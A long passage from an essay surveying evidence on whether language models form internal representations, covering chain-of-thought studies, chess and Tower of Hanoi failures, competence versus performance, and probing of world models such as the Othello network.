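Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers have a fundamental gap, and they are right about one kind of choice. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a standard model's state depends entirely on the text so far. If ten conversations are identical up to the moment when the user asks for the number, the model is in the same state in all ten, so it can't have chosen 3 in one and 8 in another. The answers can differ only if the software picks the next token at random. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to mean the mistake of treating the later answer as a report of an earlier choice.

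A model could still settle on 7 every time and answer accordingly. With randomness set close to zero, the version of GPT-4o that had scored 1.085 said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5% and to almost nothing else. Huang and colleagues see this as a bias towards seven, which people also have. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the model had settled on 7 beforehand or found it plausible only when the user mentioned it.

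Training also does little to make a model settle on a number. When two people play this game, the transcript doesn't include the number one of them has in mind. Someone predicting that player's answers from the transcript does best by spreading probability across all ten numbers, and would usually do worse by committing to one. Huang and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't reward keeping hidden states.

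Models can hold an unwritten item when it helps them predict later text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represented the word "rabbit" internally before starting a line of verse. The guessing game is therefore better evidence about what training rewards than about what a transformer can hold. Training a model on the game and rewarding consistent answers would test more directly whether it can learn to commit to an item.

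### What the text does to internal states

When a model scores better by writing out its steps, the score doesn't show what the writing changes inside the network. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied those internal changes in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They gave QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. In the ordinary version, the model can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks. A disguised version keeps the rules but changes the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it.

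QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with the first set of new names. It wrote about 16,000 tokens for each renamed puzzle, compared with 3,600 for each ordinary one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without the reasoning training, fell from 38% to zero. Across 15 sets of names, QwQ's accuracy varied from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names had a coherent meaning of their own, such as planting and harvesting.

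The researchers recorded the model's internal states at each action word throughout the chain of thought. They subtracted the average across all actions to isolate what was distinctive about each one, then compared the results across sets of names. As the chain went on, the states for words with the same role became more alike, even when one set used "attack" for picking up and another used a different word. States for different actions moved further apart. The similarity between words with the same role levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and started combining them into plans.

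Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether these changes helped by taking vectors from late in successful chains and mixing them into the states for the action words early in the chains for other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. Vectors averaged over all the sets worked better than vectors from the matching set, which suggests that the useful part was the action's role in the puzzle, not the particular word.

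Adding random vectors in the first ten layers also raised accuracy, perhaps by weakening the misleading ordinary meaning of words like "attack". The gains from about layer 20 onwards are therefore better evidence that the model used the refined states. Even there the effect seems modest. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, and the model kept reasonable accuracy when a single vector replaced the vectors for all the actions.

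The adaptation doesn't seem to require a reasoning model. When the researchers fed QwQ's reasoning chains to the base model it was built from, the base model's states changed in much the same way, but a little more slowly. The main difference is that the base model wouldn't write such a chain itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They mainly studied seven Qwen2.5-7B models at different stages of training, and repeated some experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B models. They trained probes to read the correct answer from the model's internal state at the last token. Later training made the answer only slightly easier to read from this state before the model had written anything. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, the largest improvement over the base model was 2 points for the probe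 and 30 points for the written answers.

As the models wrote, the right answer became easier for a probe to read on hard reasoning problems. On factual questions, which need little reasoning, it stayed about as easy to read. On an easy deduction task, where the probe was nearly perfect from the start, a long chain of reasoning made the probe less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the instruction-tuned model text from different sources. Rows of dots, repeated copies of the question and reasoning chains about unrelated problems didn't make the answer easier to read. Chains from another model moved the readings towards that model's results, so chains from a better reasoner produced better readings. They conclude that the change comes from the meaning of the text, not from the extra computation or the differences between the models' weights.

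One weakness of this evidence is that a good chain often comes close to stating the answer. Some of the improvement may come from the network reading the text, with little further internal reasoning. Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that probes couldn't reliably read the final answer far in advance. In multi-step problems, the answer appeared only after the model had done the relevant local computation. This makes it less likely that the model usually has the answer ready and then writes out steps it doesn't need.

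### Evidence that the words matter less

Other experiments suggest that a chain can work without its ordinary meaning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper, which Merrill co-wrote, showing that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. Models trained only on correct chains also sometimes wrote invalid steps but still reached the right solution.

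Both groups trained small transformers for narrow tasks. Their results show what a chain can do after suitable training, but not that large general models use their own chains this way. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, dots and irrelevant chains did not help a model that hadn't learned to use them.

Filler text does help some large models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests from September 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after a competition maths question raised the model's score from 77% to about 89%. The same kind of filler made no difference where Astra already scored 100%, and a short run of it lowered the score on one strategic task by 14 points.

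Filler gives the network more positions to work on in parallel, but it doesn't carry a new result back to the first layer. In the cup problem, a row of dots would give the model more room to combine swaps at once, without adding any rounds. Words can add rounds because each one can depend on the result before it.

A third kind of evidence comes from removing steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by open-weight reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Cutting half of the steps barely reduced performance. Much of a chain may be padding, but a step can also have little effect because the chain records the same result elsewhere, in which case the model may still need that result.

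Kambhampati thinks that a chain of thought mainly helps a model retrieve something from its training. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words barely matter as long as they help you remember. He calls the process "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. This would explain why a chain of thought can help even when its text is strange. It would also fit the models' steady progress in maths and coding, where training can check each result and supply many examples of successful steps.

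This view is consistent with the finding that irrelevant chains don't help, since relevant words are also better cues for retrieval. Following the ball through a long list of swaps is harder to explain by retrieval alone. The training data may contain many similar puzzles, but it won't contain the ball's position in this one, so the model needs to work out the position and keep it somewhere.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical reading and says the company's model reasons "like a human would". He also says the failures Apple researchers reported in 2025 came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on them.

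### When correct text goes unused

Written reasoning can be correct and still fail to determine the model's answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave five models problems that required applying a logical operation several times in a row. Some operations were familiar, such as AND. Others had invented names, such as BLIF, and were defined in a table.

Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 seven-step problems wrong. In all 31, it wrote every step correctly and reached "True" in the last one, but then answered "False". Rao and colleagues showed these written steps to Claude in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30.

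The text therefore contained the needed value in a form that the same model could read, but something in the original context, perhaps a bias towards "False", overrode it. In a separate run, a prompt that made Claude look up and state each step reduced its errors from 34 in 300 to none.

This seems to be rare. Claude's accuracy recovered on problems with eight steps, while GPT-4o and o3-mini made almost no mistakes at either length. But it is a written counterpart of the apple experiment, in which the right count could be read from inside models that gave the wrong number. Writing a record out doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

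### How much can models do without writing?

The amount a model can do without writing out its reasoning has grown quickly. One measure is the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at between 8 minutes and an hour without written reasoning, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only maths problems. The earlier GPT-5.5 managed about 3 minutes on a similar set of tests.

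The estimate for Astra depends heavily on an assumption about how it would do on long tasks. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The best fit to only the real results on questions with one-token answers was 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might solve many tasks of two to four hours, and that the data supported only a figure above 8 minutes.

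A single figure also leaves out big differences between tasks. Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes for competition maths and 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry restricts the others.

In an informal test by Subramani, models became less accurate as a question required more steps. Subramani asked which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, and to 20% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the simplest version and zero on the other two.

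Some of this progress may come from designs that reuse layers. The AI researcher Raschka explains that a looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. The small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B has 22 layers and uses them twice, so each vector goes through 44 layers of computation. The Information, a news site, reported that Astra is also a looped transformer, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

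Even one extra loop could help with questions like the one about the airport. Subramani suggests that looping lets the early layers run again and retrieve a fact about something that emerged only in the late layers, while passing back much more information than a single written token can hold.

Researchers have also built models that replace written steps with internal ones. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes Coconut, a version of the early model GPT-2 that feeds its final vector back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so one token can carry at most about 16 bits, while the vector can carry far more.

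On one test of logical reasoning, Coconut matched a GPT-2 with written reasoning at 98.8% while using about a tenth as many tokens. On another, it scored 97% to the GPT-2's 77.5%, but it did worse on elementary maths, with 34% against 43%. Although the model was very small, these scores show that a model can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next without writing them as text.

### Is the text part of the system?

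Whether a chain of thought counts as one of the system's representations depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the network during one forward pass, the text is part of its input. If the system also includes the text the network writes and rereads, then "the ball is at 4" can meet Harding's criteria, because it carries information about the ball, later steps use it, and it could be wrong. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers similarly argued in 1998 that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his memory.

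Huang and colleagues call written reasoning an "architectural bypass" and point out that schools still test arithmetic though pupils have calculators. The comparison is fair if the question is what the network can do unaided, but it is less relevant to whether the whole system can reason, because people also use paper for long calculations.

Text meets some of Marcus's requirements for a representation. A written "4" persists while it stays in the context window, and it doesn't change when the topic does. Updating is more awkward because the model usually can't erase the earlier "5". It has to write the new position further down and pick out the latest one when it reads.

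Reading also requires internal states. The network has to turn the "4" into a vector, move that information to the token it is processing, and combine it with the next swap. Written reasoning can therefore replace a lasting internal record of the ball's position, but the network still needs to represent that position briefly at each step.

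## What can be inferred from right and wrong answers alone?

Most arguments about what language models represent start from their answers, because anyone with a chatbot can collect them. Critics infer from wrong answers that a model lacks a representation, while defenders infer from right answers that it has one. Chess is useful for examining both inferences because a simple program can check whether a move is legal and a strong chess engine can evaluate how good it is.

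### Marcus's argument from illegal moves

At the end of June 2025, Marcus published an essay arguing that illegal chess moves show that large language models lack a world model. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered that only knights can jump. But in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT jumped its queen over a knight. At Marcus's request, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested OpenAI's newer reasoning model o3, and got it to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another. In one position, o3 took a knight with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the black queen.

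The argument is stronger than an inference from failure alone. ChatGPT can state the rule it broke, and its training data probably include millions of games, so neither ignorance of the rules nor a lack of examples explains the illegal move. Marcus also finds that models get lost in the middle of the game. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, and a model can get through a standard opening by continuing familiar sequences. By the middle of the game there are billions, so memory is much less help. A player with an accurate record of the board shouldn't show this pattern, because it is no harder to see that a knight blocks the queen on move 30 than on move 5.

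Marcus adds that chess should be an easy case because its rules have long been stable and Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s already kept a record of the board. The same explanation would cover failures elsewhere. When Marcus played tic-tac-toe against xAI's Grok 3 with y and z in place of X and O, he won in four moves, and Grok kept playing as if he hadn't.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this style of argument the robustness strategy. In their example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests, so the tutor suspects cheating or memorised answers. A system with an ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one of them, and no other explanation of the failure is equally good, the ability is no longer the best explanation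 of its successes elsewhere. Unlike the argument from premise 2, this only lowers our confidence that the system has the ability.

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt have argued that language models can encode a small set of simple facts faithfully but fail to decode them faithfully. In a note on this explanation, Marcus suspects that encoding also fails once the facts become more numerous or complicated. An illegal move alone would not show whether encoding or decoding had failed.

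### How models play chess now

Marcus's examples come from models that are now more than a year old. Just after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus reported that it still had trouble following the rules, but some newer models do much better. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models from February 2026 played 40 games against each opponent without a list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the software reported only that the move was invalid. A model that failed four times on the same turn lost the game.

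Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one. o3, the model Acher had tested, was in a middle group that needed up to about 1.7. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. These counts include moves in the wrong format as well as illegal ones. The pattern Marcus described is still visible in the weaker models, which typically made only 10% to 20% of their retries in the first half of the game. They often left their king in check.

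The best models also play chess reasonably well. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol play 32 games each against chess engines. They estimated the models' ratings at 2201 and 2071 on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. These are the ratings of strong amateurs, though so few games give only a rough estimate.

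The best models therefore probably have some usable representation of the board when they choose a move. The evidence that they keep one from move to move, as Marcus's definition requires, is weaker, because Game Arena prints the current position in the prompt at every turn. A model can read the board afresh each time, much as Brooks's robots checked their sensors. This also means that the remaining illegal moves more likely come from misreading the position, or failing to work out which moves it allows, than from forgetting it. A test that supplied only the moves so far would give better evidence of whether models keep a representation between turns.

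An illegal move is stronger evidence than a weak one that a model lacks an internal representation of the board. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with a single best move, and no leading model had found 40% of those moves when the test came out in December 2025. Five people rated between 1700 and 2400 each tried about 20 of the positions, which were somewhat harder than average, and found between 40% and 75% of the best moves. The lowest scorer's result is no reason to think they had lost track of the pieces, because a player can see the whole board and still look too few moves ahead.

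Bhaskar and colleagues also made two models that fail similarly for different reasons. Both are variants of their main system, which connects a small language model to a specialised chess network through layers that let the language model read the chess network's internal states. They trained these layers on questions about chess positions, then trained the system to recommend and explain moves. One variant had no chess network and received the position as text, while the other kept the chess network but skipped the training on questions about positions.

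| Version | Estimated rating | Puzzles where the first move wasn't a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system at the same stage | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without the chess network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without training to read the chess network | 514 | 1.3% |

Another model lost all 32 of its games and got a rating of 514. One version lacked the chess network's representation of the position, while the other had it but had barely learned to read it. Someone who saw only the games couldn't have told which version was which.

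### The Tower of Hanoi

The Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) led to a similar dispute. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had room for more.

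Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told him that supplying the solution algorithm didn't help at all. This failure is more informative than a wrong answer, because the model had been given a method and only had to carry it out.

Critics of the study blamed the test. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767, and one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was getting too long, and that the models could write a short program to print it instead. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, but the study counted them as failures.

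The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right. The objection about length holds for 15 discs but not for eight, which need only 255 moves. Occasional slips don't explain the drop between seven and eight discs either. A model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would complete the 127 moves for seven discs about 78% of the time and the 255 moves for eight about 60%. Claude almost never solved eight, so its error rate per move must have risen, but the cause can't be inferred from the scores alone.

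Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but he attributes this to their limited memory and argues that the same limit shouldn't apply to a system with gigabytes of memory. But a model can't use all of its hardware's memory as working memory. It can keep track of the discs only in its internal states and in the text it writes.

Sébastien Bubeck claims that a training quirk caused these failures and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have it. If he is right, the failures are irrelevant to current models, but we still don't know what was wrong with the older ones. New training could have removed an obstacle to an ability the older models already had, or added the ability itself.

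### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the gap between competence and performance with two students, one who lacks competence but performs well by cheating, and another who knows the subject but performs badly out of anxiety. They complain that researchers who study language models often warn against being too impressed by good performance but seldom apply the same caution to bad performance.

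The first of the three causes that they think can hide a model's competence is an extra demand made by the test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar, using pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was better English and told it to respond with 1 or 2. In another, they just compared the probabilities that the model gave the two sentences. The second method often produced better results. A model may assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence but be bad at answering questions *about* sentences.

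A second cause is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn, an experimental model that can refine its internal state for a variable number of rounds before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds, it gave "jars" the higher probability, but after more rounds it favored "glow sticks", which is correct. The weights and the sentence were the same each time, so the first answer didn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

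Their third cause is interference between mechanisms. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network learned a general method that could handle new sums, but it had also memorised the answers to its training examples. The memorised answers kept interfering with the general method, and the network did well on new sums only after further training removed them.

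Grzankowski and colleagues discuss how language models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", a failure that resembles a problem of perception. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to its letters. The researchers compare other errors to human cognitive biases. For example, people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though the Bible says Noah built it. Their failure to notice the wrong name doesn't show that they have no record of the story.

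### When is an excuse legitimate?

This distinction could make claims of competence unfalsifiable. If a defender can always blame a failure on the format, the tokens or some unknown interference, no wrong answer will count against a model. The defender therefore needs evidence for that explanation besides the failure itself.

Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of Hu and Frank suggests that an obstacle can excuse a model's wrong answers only if it meets two requirements. It must actually lower performance, which researchers can check by removing it, and it must be independent of the ability in question. Difficulty with judging sentences explicitly can be an excuse on a grammar test, because explicit judgment is a different ability from sensitivity to grammar. In chess, being unable to work out where the pieces are is not an excuse, because a model of the board is what Marcus says is missing.

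A model's wrong answers can reflect how it was tested rather than a lack of ability. One study found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen later added a few examples to the prompt to make the comparison fairer, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. The models may have learned the task from those examples, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because a handful is very little from which to learn a difficult grammatical skill. Lepori and colleagues tried a similar remedy in one of their tasks, and their models continued to struggle.

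Researchers must also avoid removing the work they want to test. Suppose a chess model makes many illegal moves until someone gives it a list of the legal ones. The model no longer has to work out from the board which moves are legal, so the improvement doesn't show that it already had an accurate representation of the board. It would be better to leave that work to the model and change something else, such as the notation.

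A dispute over analogies is harder to settle. In a typical problem, ABC changes to ABE, and the model must make the same kind of change to MNO. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on problems that used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, and that models count badly without tools.

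If trouble with counting explains the models' mistakes on letter analogies, they should make more mistakes when the letters are further apart and fewer when the prompt numbers the letters. They should also have trouble with tasks that require the same kind of counting but no analogies. If these predictions fail, the explanation should lose support. Millière and Rathkopf add that people have to keep count too, though people who can look back at the alphabet may find this easier than models do.

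Critics' explanations also need to be falsifiable. Marcus attributes everything language models do to "mimicry", which would be unfalsifiable if it covered every success. But his account of chess predicts that play should get worse as games move away from familiar positions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the strongest models were roughly level with their opponents early on and built their advantage in the middlegame and endgame. This is some evidence against the prediction, but the opponents were other language models, so the result may partly reflect how badly those opponents played.

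### How much should one wrong answer count?

Bayesian probability shows how much other causes of failure matter. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has a representational deficit, meaning that it lacks the representation a task requires. Suppose also that a model with the deficit would get a certain question wrong 90% of the time. If a model without the deficit would get it wrong only 5% of the time, then after a wrong answer the probability of a deficit is:

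(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose that other causes are common, so that a model *without* the deficit would also get the question wrong 60% of the time. The calculation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The same wrong answer raises the probability of a deficit to 95% in the first case but only to 60% in the second. Removing other causes of failure makes a wrong answer more informative. If a better version of the question reduced the chance that a model without the deficit answers wrongly from 60% to 10%, a wrong answer would raise the probability of a deficit from 50% to 90%.

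Asking more questions helps only if they don't share the same problem. In the second case, five wrong answers would raise the probability to about 88% if each could independently go wrong for other reasons. But if one cause, such as a confusing format, could make all five wrong together, they would be no stronger evidence than one wrong answer, and the probability would stay at 60%. A hundred questions in the same format can therefore be weaker evidence than a few in different formats.

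How strongly a right answer counts against a deficit also depends on how often a model with the deficit would give one. Suppose a model without the deficit would answer correctly 95% of the time. If a model with the deficit would do so only 10% of the time, a right answer reduces the probability of a deficit from 50% to about 10%. But if a shortcut would let a model with the deficit answer correctly 90% of the time, a right answer reduces that probability only to 49%.

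### Good directions from an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the game Connect Four to illustrate such a shortcut. Players take turns dropping discs into one of seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. Each column holds six discs, so no move can be illegal before the seventh. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will usually play legally for a long time, so its legal moves are almost no evidence that it represents the board.

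In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on street directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in New York. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and they were very good at finding a route to a given destination. These results seem to show that the models had learned the street map.

The researchers tested this by comparing answers across related routes. Suppose one taxi reaches an intersection from the north and another from the west, both with the same destination. The same directions are possible for both taxis from then on, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. If it accepts a sequence of turns after one route and rejects it after the other, it is treating the same intersection as two different places.

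A second test compares routes that end at *different* intersections. Some sequences of turns will be possible from one intersection but not the other, and a model with a coherent map should accept each sequence only where it is possible. Both tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with a finite number of states. In such a machine, two histories lead to equivalent states exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

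The taxi models often failed these tests even though nearly all their individual turns were legal. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it included streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. These flaws caused trips to fail when the taxis had to take detours. Closing just 1% of the streets reduced the share of successful trips from nearly 100% to 67%.

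This is better evidence of a deficit than a list of wrong turns, because it shows a specific inconsistency between answers. The detour test also shows why ordinary scores were misleading. A model that has learned good routes rarely needs to know what happens off them, so a faulty map causes few errors until something blocks the way. Vafa and colleagues found a related effect in Othello, where a model trained on random games did better on their tests than one trained on championship games, perhaps because random games include bad moves that experts avoid, and so show more of what the rules allow.

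Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* concludes that large language models, including the strongest ones, have no accurate picture of how the world works. This evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. The taxi models learned only from directions, so their failures don't establish what a model trained on maps, guidebooks and much else would do. Vafa and colleagues also tested some general language models, but on a small seating puzzle. Those models could often solve the puzzle and still treat equivalent descriptions of the seating differently.

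The street map is also a reconstruction from the models' outputs. Probes could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal states, so the models may have represented the taxi's location but lacked a consistent way of using it. By the looser definitions, they did represent the location, even though no possible city could fit the directions they gave.

### Orbits without gravity

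A model can also predict well without representing the law behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. The simulations followed Newton's law, on which the force between two bodies is:

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

*m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between the bodies, and *G* is a constant. To test whether the transformer had learned something like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to output forces instead of positions. They then used a program to search for simple formulas that summarised the predicted forces. The formulas made no physical sense, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another. If the transformer had learned Newton's law, the program should have found the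 same formula each time.

Vafa and colleagues call the general method behind this an inductive bias probe. They train the model further on a few examples of a new task whose right answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board, and then compare its answers on new inputs. The model should give the same answer to inputs that share a state, but be free to give different answers to inputs that don't. In Othello, models tended to treat two boards with the same legal next moves as alike, even if the pieces were in different places. This is a sensible way to group boards for a system trained only to predict the next move.

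The transformer may have represented the planets' orbits without representing Newton's law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and anyone who works out the ellipse from a planet's earlier positions can predict where it will go next. If the transformer did something similar, its representation would be good enough for orbits but no use for working out how a cannonball falls. The method also changes the model's weights, so a poor result might mean that the relevant information was there but hard to reach with so little extra training.

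### The same picture from different networks

The taxi and orbit studies found hidden faults by asking the models further questions. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that two networks can give nearly identical answers and still differ greatly internally.

Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took the coordinates of a point and output its colour. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and the site produced slightly altered versions of them. Over many generations, this led to recognisable images, including a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to make another network draw the same skull.

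The two skulls looked the same, but changing a single weight had very different effects in the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing weights distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to parts of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it computed what should be one thing, such as the symmetry between the two sides of the face, in several disconnected pieces. They also call it *entangled*, because things that should vary separately affected one another.

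They suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it could make them worse at generalising, being creative and learning. This is still a hypothesis for language models, since the detailed evidence comes from a few tiny networks that draw pictures. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, in which people rewarded interesting changes over many generations, so the comparison doesn't show that training on varied data normally leads to disorder.

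Even so, the skull example shows that right answers can't always reveal how two networks differ. The further questions about taxi routes were informative because the models answered them wrongly. Researchers could ask either skull network only what colour a given point should be, and the two networks agreed on almost every point. The difference appeared only when the researchers changed the weights.

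## How can a representation be tested for without relying on the model's answers?

Anyone with a language model's weights can record every number the model computes and change any of them during a run, whether or not the model's answer is right.

Researchers mainly use four tests. Each supports a stronger conclusion than the one above it in this table.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
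|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a small classifier to read the property from internal states | The information is there in a form that this kind of classifier can read | Another classifier, layer or way of labelling the property might work |
| Removal | Erases the information and reruns the task | The task depends on something in what was erased | The network may have a second copy or another method |
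| Replacement | Changes the encoded value and predicts the new output | Later layers treat the state as having the proposed meaning | Later layers may read a different part of the state, or undo the change |
| Transfer | Makes the same change during a different task | More than one task uses the state | The second task may rely on a separate record |

The network trained on Othello moves, first studied in 2022, is the standard example. It is tiny by current standards, but the game is simple enough for researchers to check any claim about it. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

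In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Both versions were given only the list of moves in each game. The first version's top prediction was almost never an illegal move, while the second's was illegal 5.17% of the time.

### Probes

Li and colleagues ran the network on many games and recorded its internal state, 512 numbers per layer, after each move. They paired each state with the true board, which a simple program can work out from the moves. They trained a probe on 80% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Testing on held-out pairs is essential because a probe can memorise its training examples.

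A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible state of a square (black, white or empty). It misread at least 20.4% of squares at every one of the model's layers. A second probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, misread 1.7% at the model's best layer.

These error rates need a baseline for comparison. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. A more demanding baseline is the same network before training, with random weights. Both kinds of probe get about a quarter of the squares wrong on that network, because even random processing preserves some trace of the moves. With a linear probe, the trained network's error rate was only slightly lower than the random network's, but with the nonlinear probe it was far lower. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend a similar comparison when testing for world models in general.

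Other baselines use only the input. A square is occupied once someone has played on it, so anyone can read the occupied squares from the list of moves. Finding this information inside the network is therefore unsurprising. The more interesting question is whether the network tracks the colour of each piece.

A probe might also learn the task itself rather than detect what the network represents. Harding describes a check for this, called a control task, that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised. In a study of parts of speech, for example, a researcher would give words arbitrary labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. A probe can do this only by memorising the labels. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity would be only five points,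 and the 97% would be weak evidence about the network.

A control task detects a probe that memorises, but not one that has learned the rules of Othello, because the task's arbitrary labels follow no rules. The untrained network is a better check for rule learning. If the nonlinear probe could work out the board from any trace of the moves, it should have succeeded on that network too, but it didn't.

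Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each disc. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the labels were based on colour.

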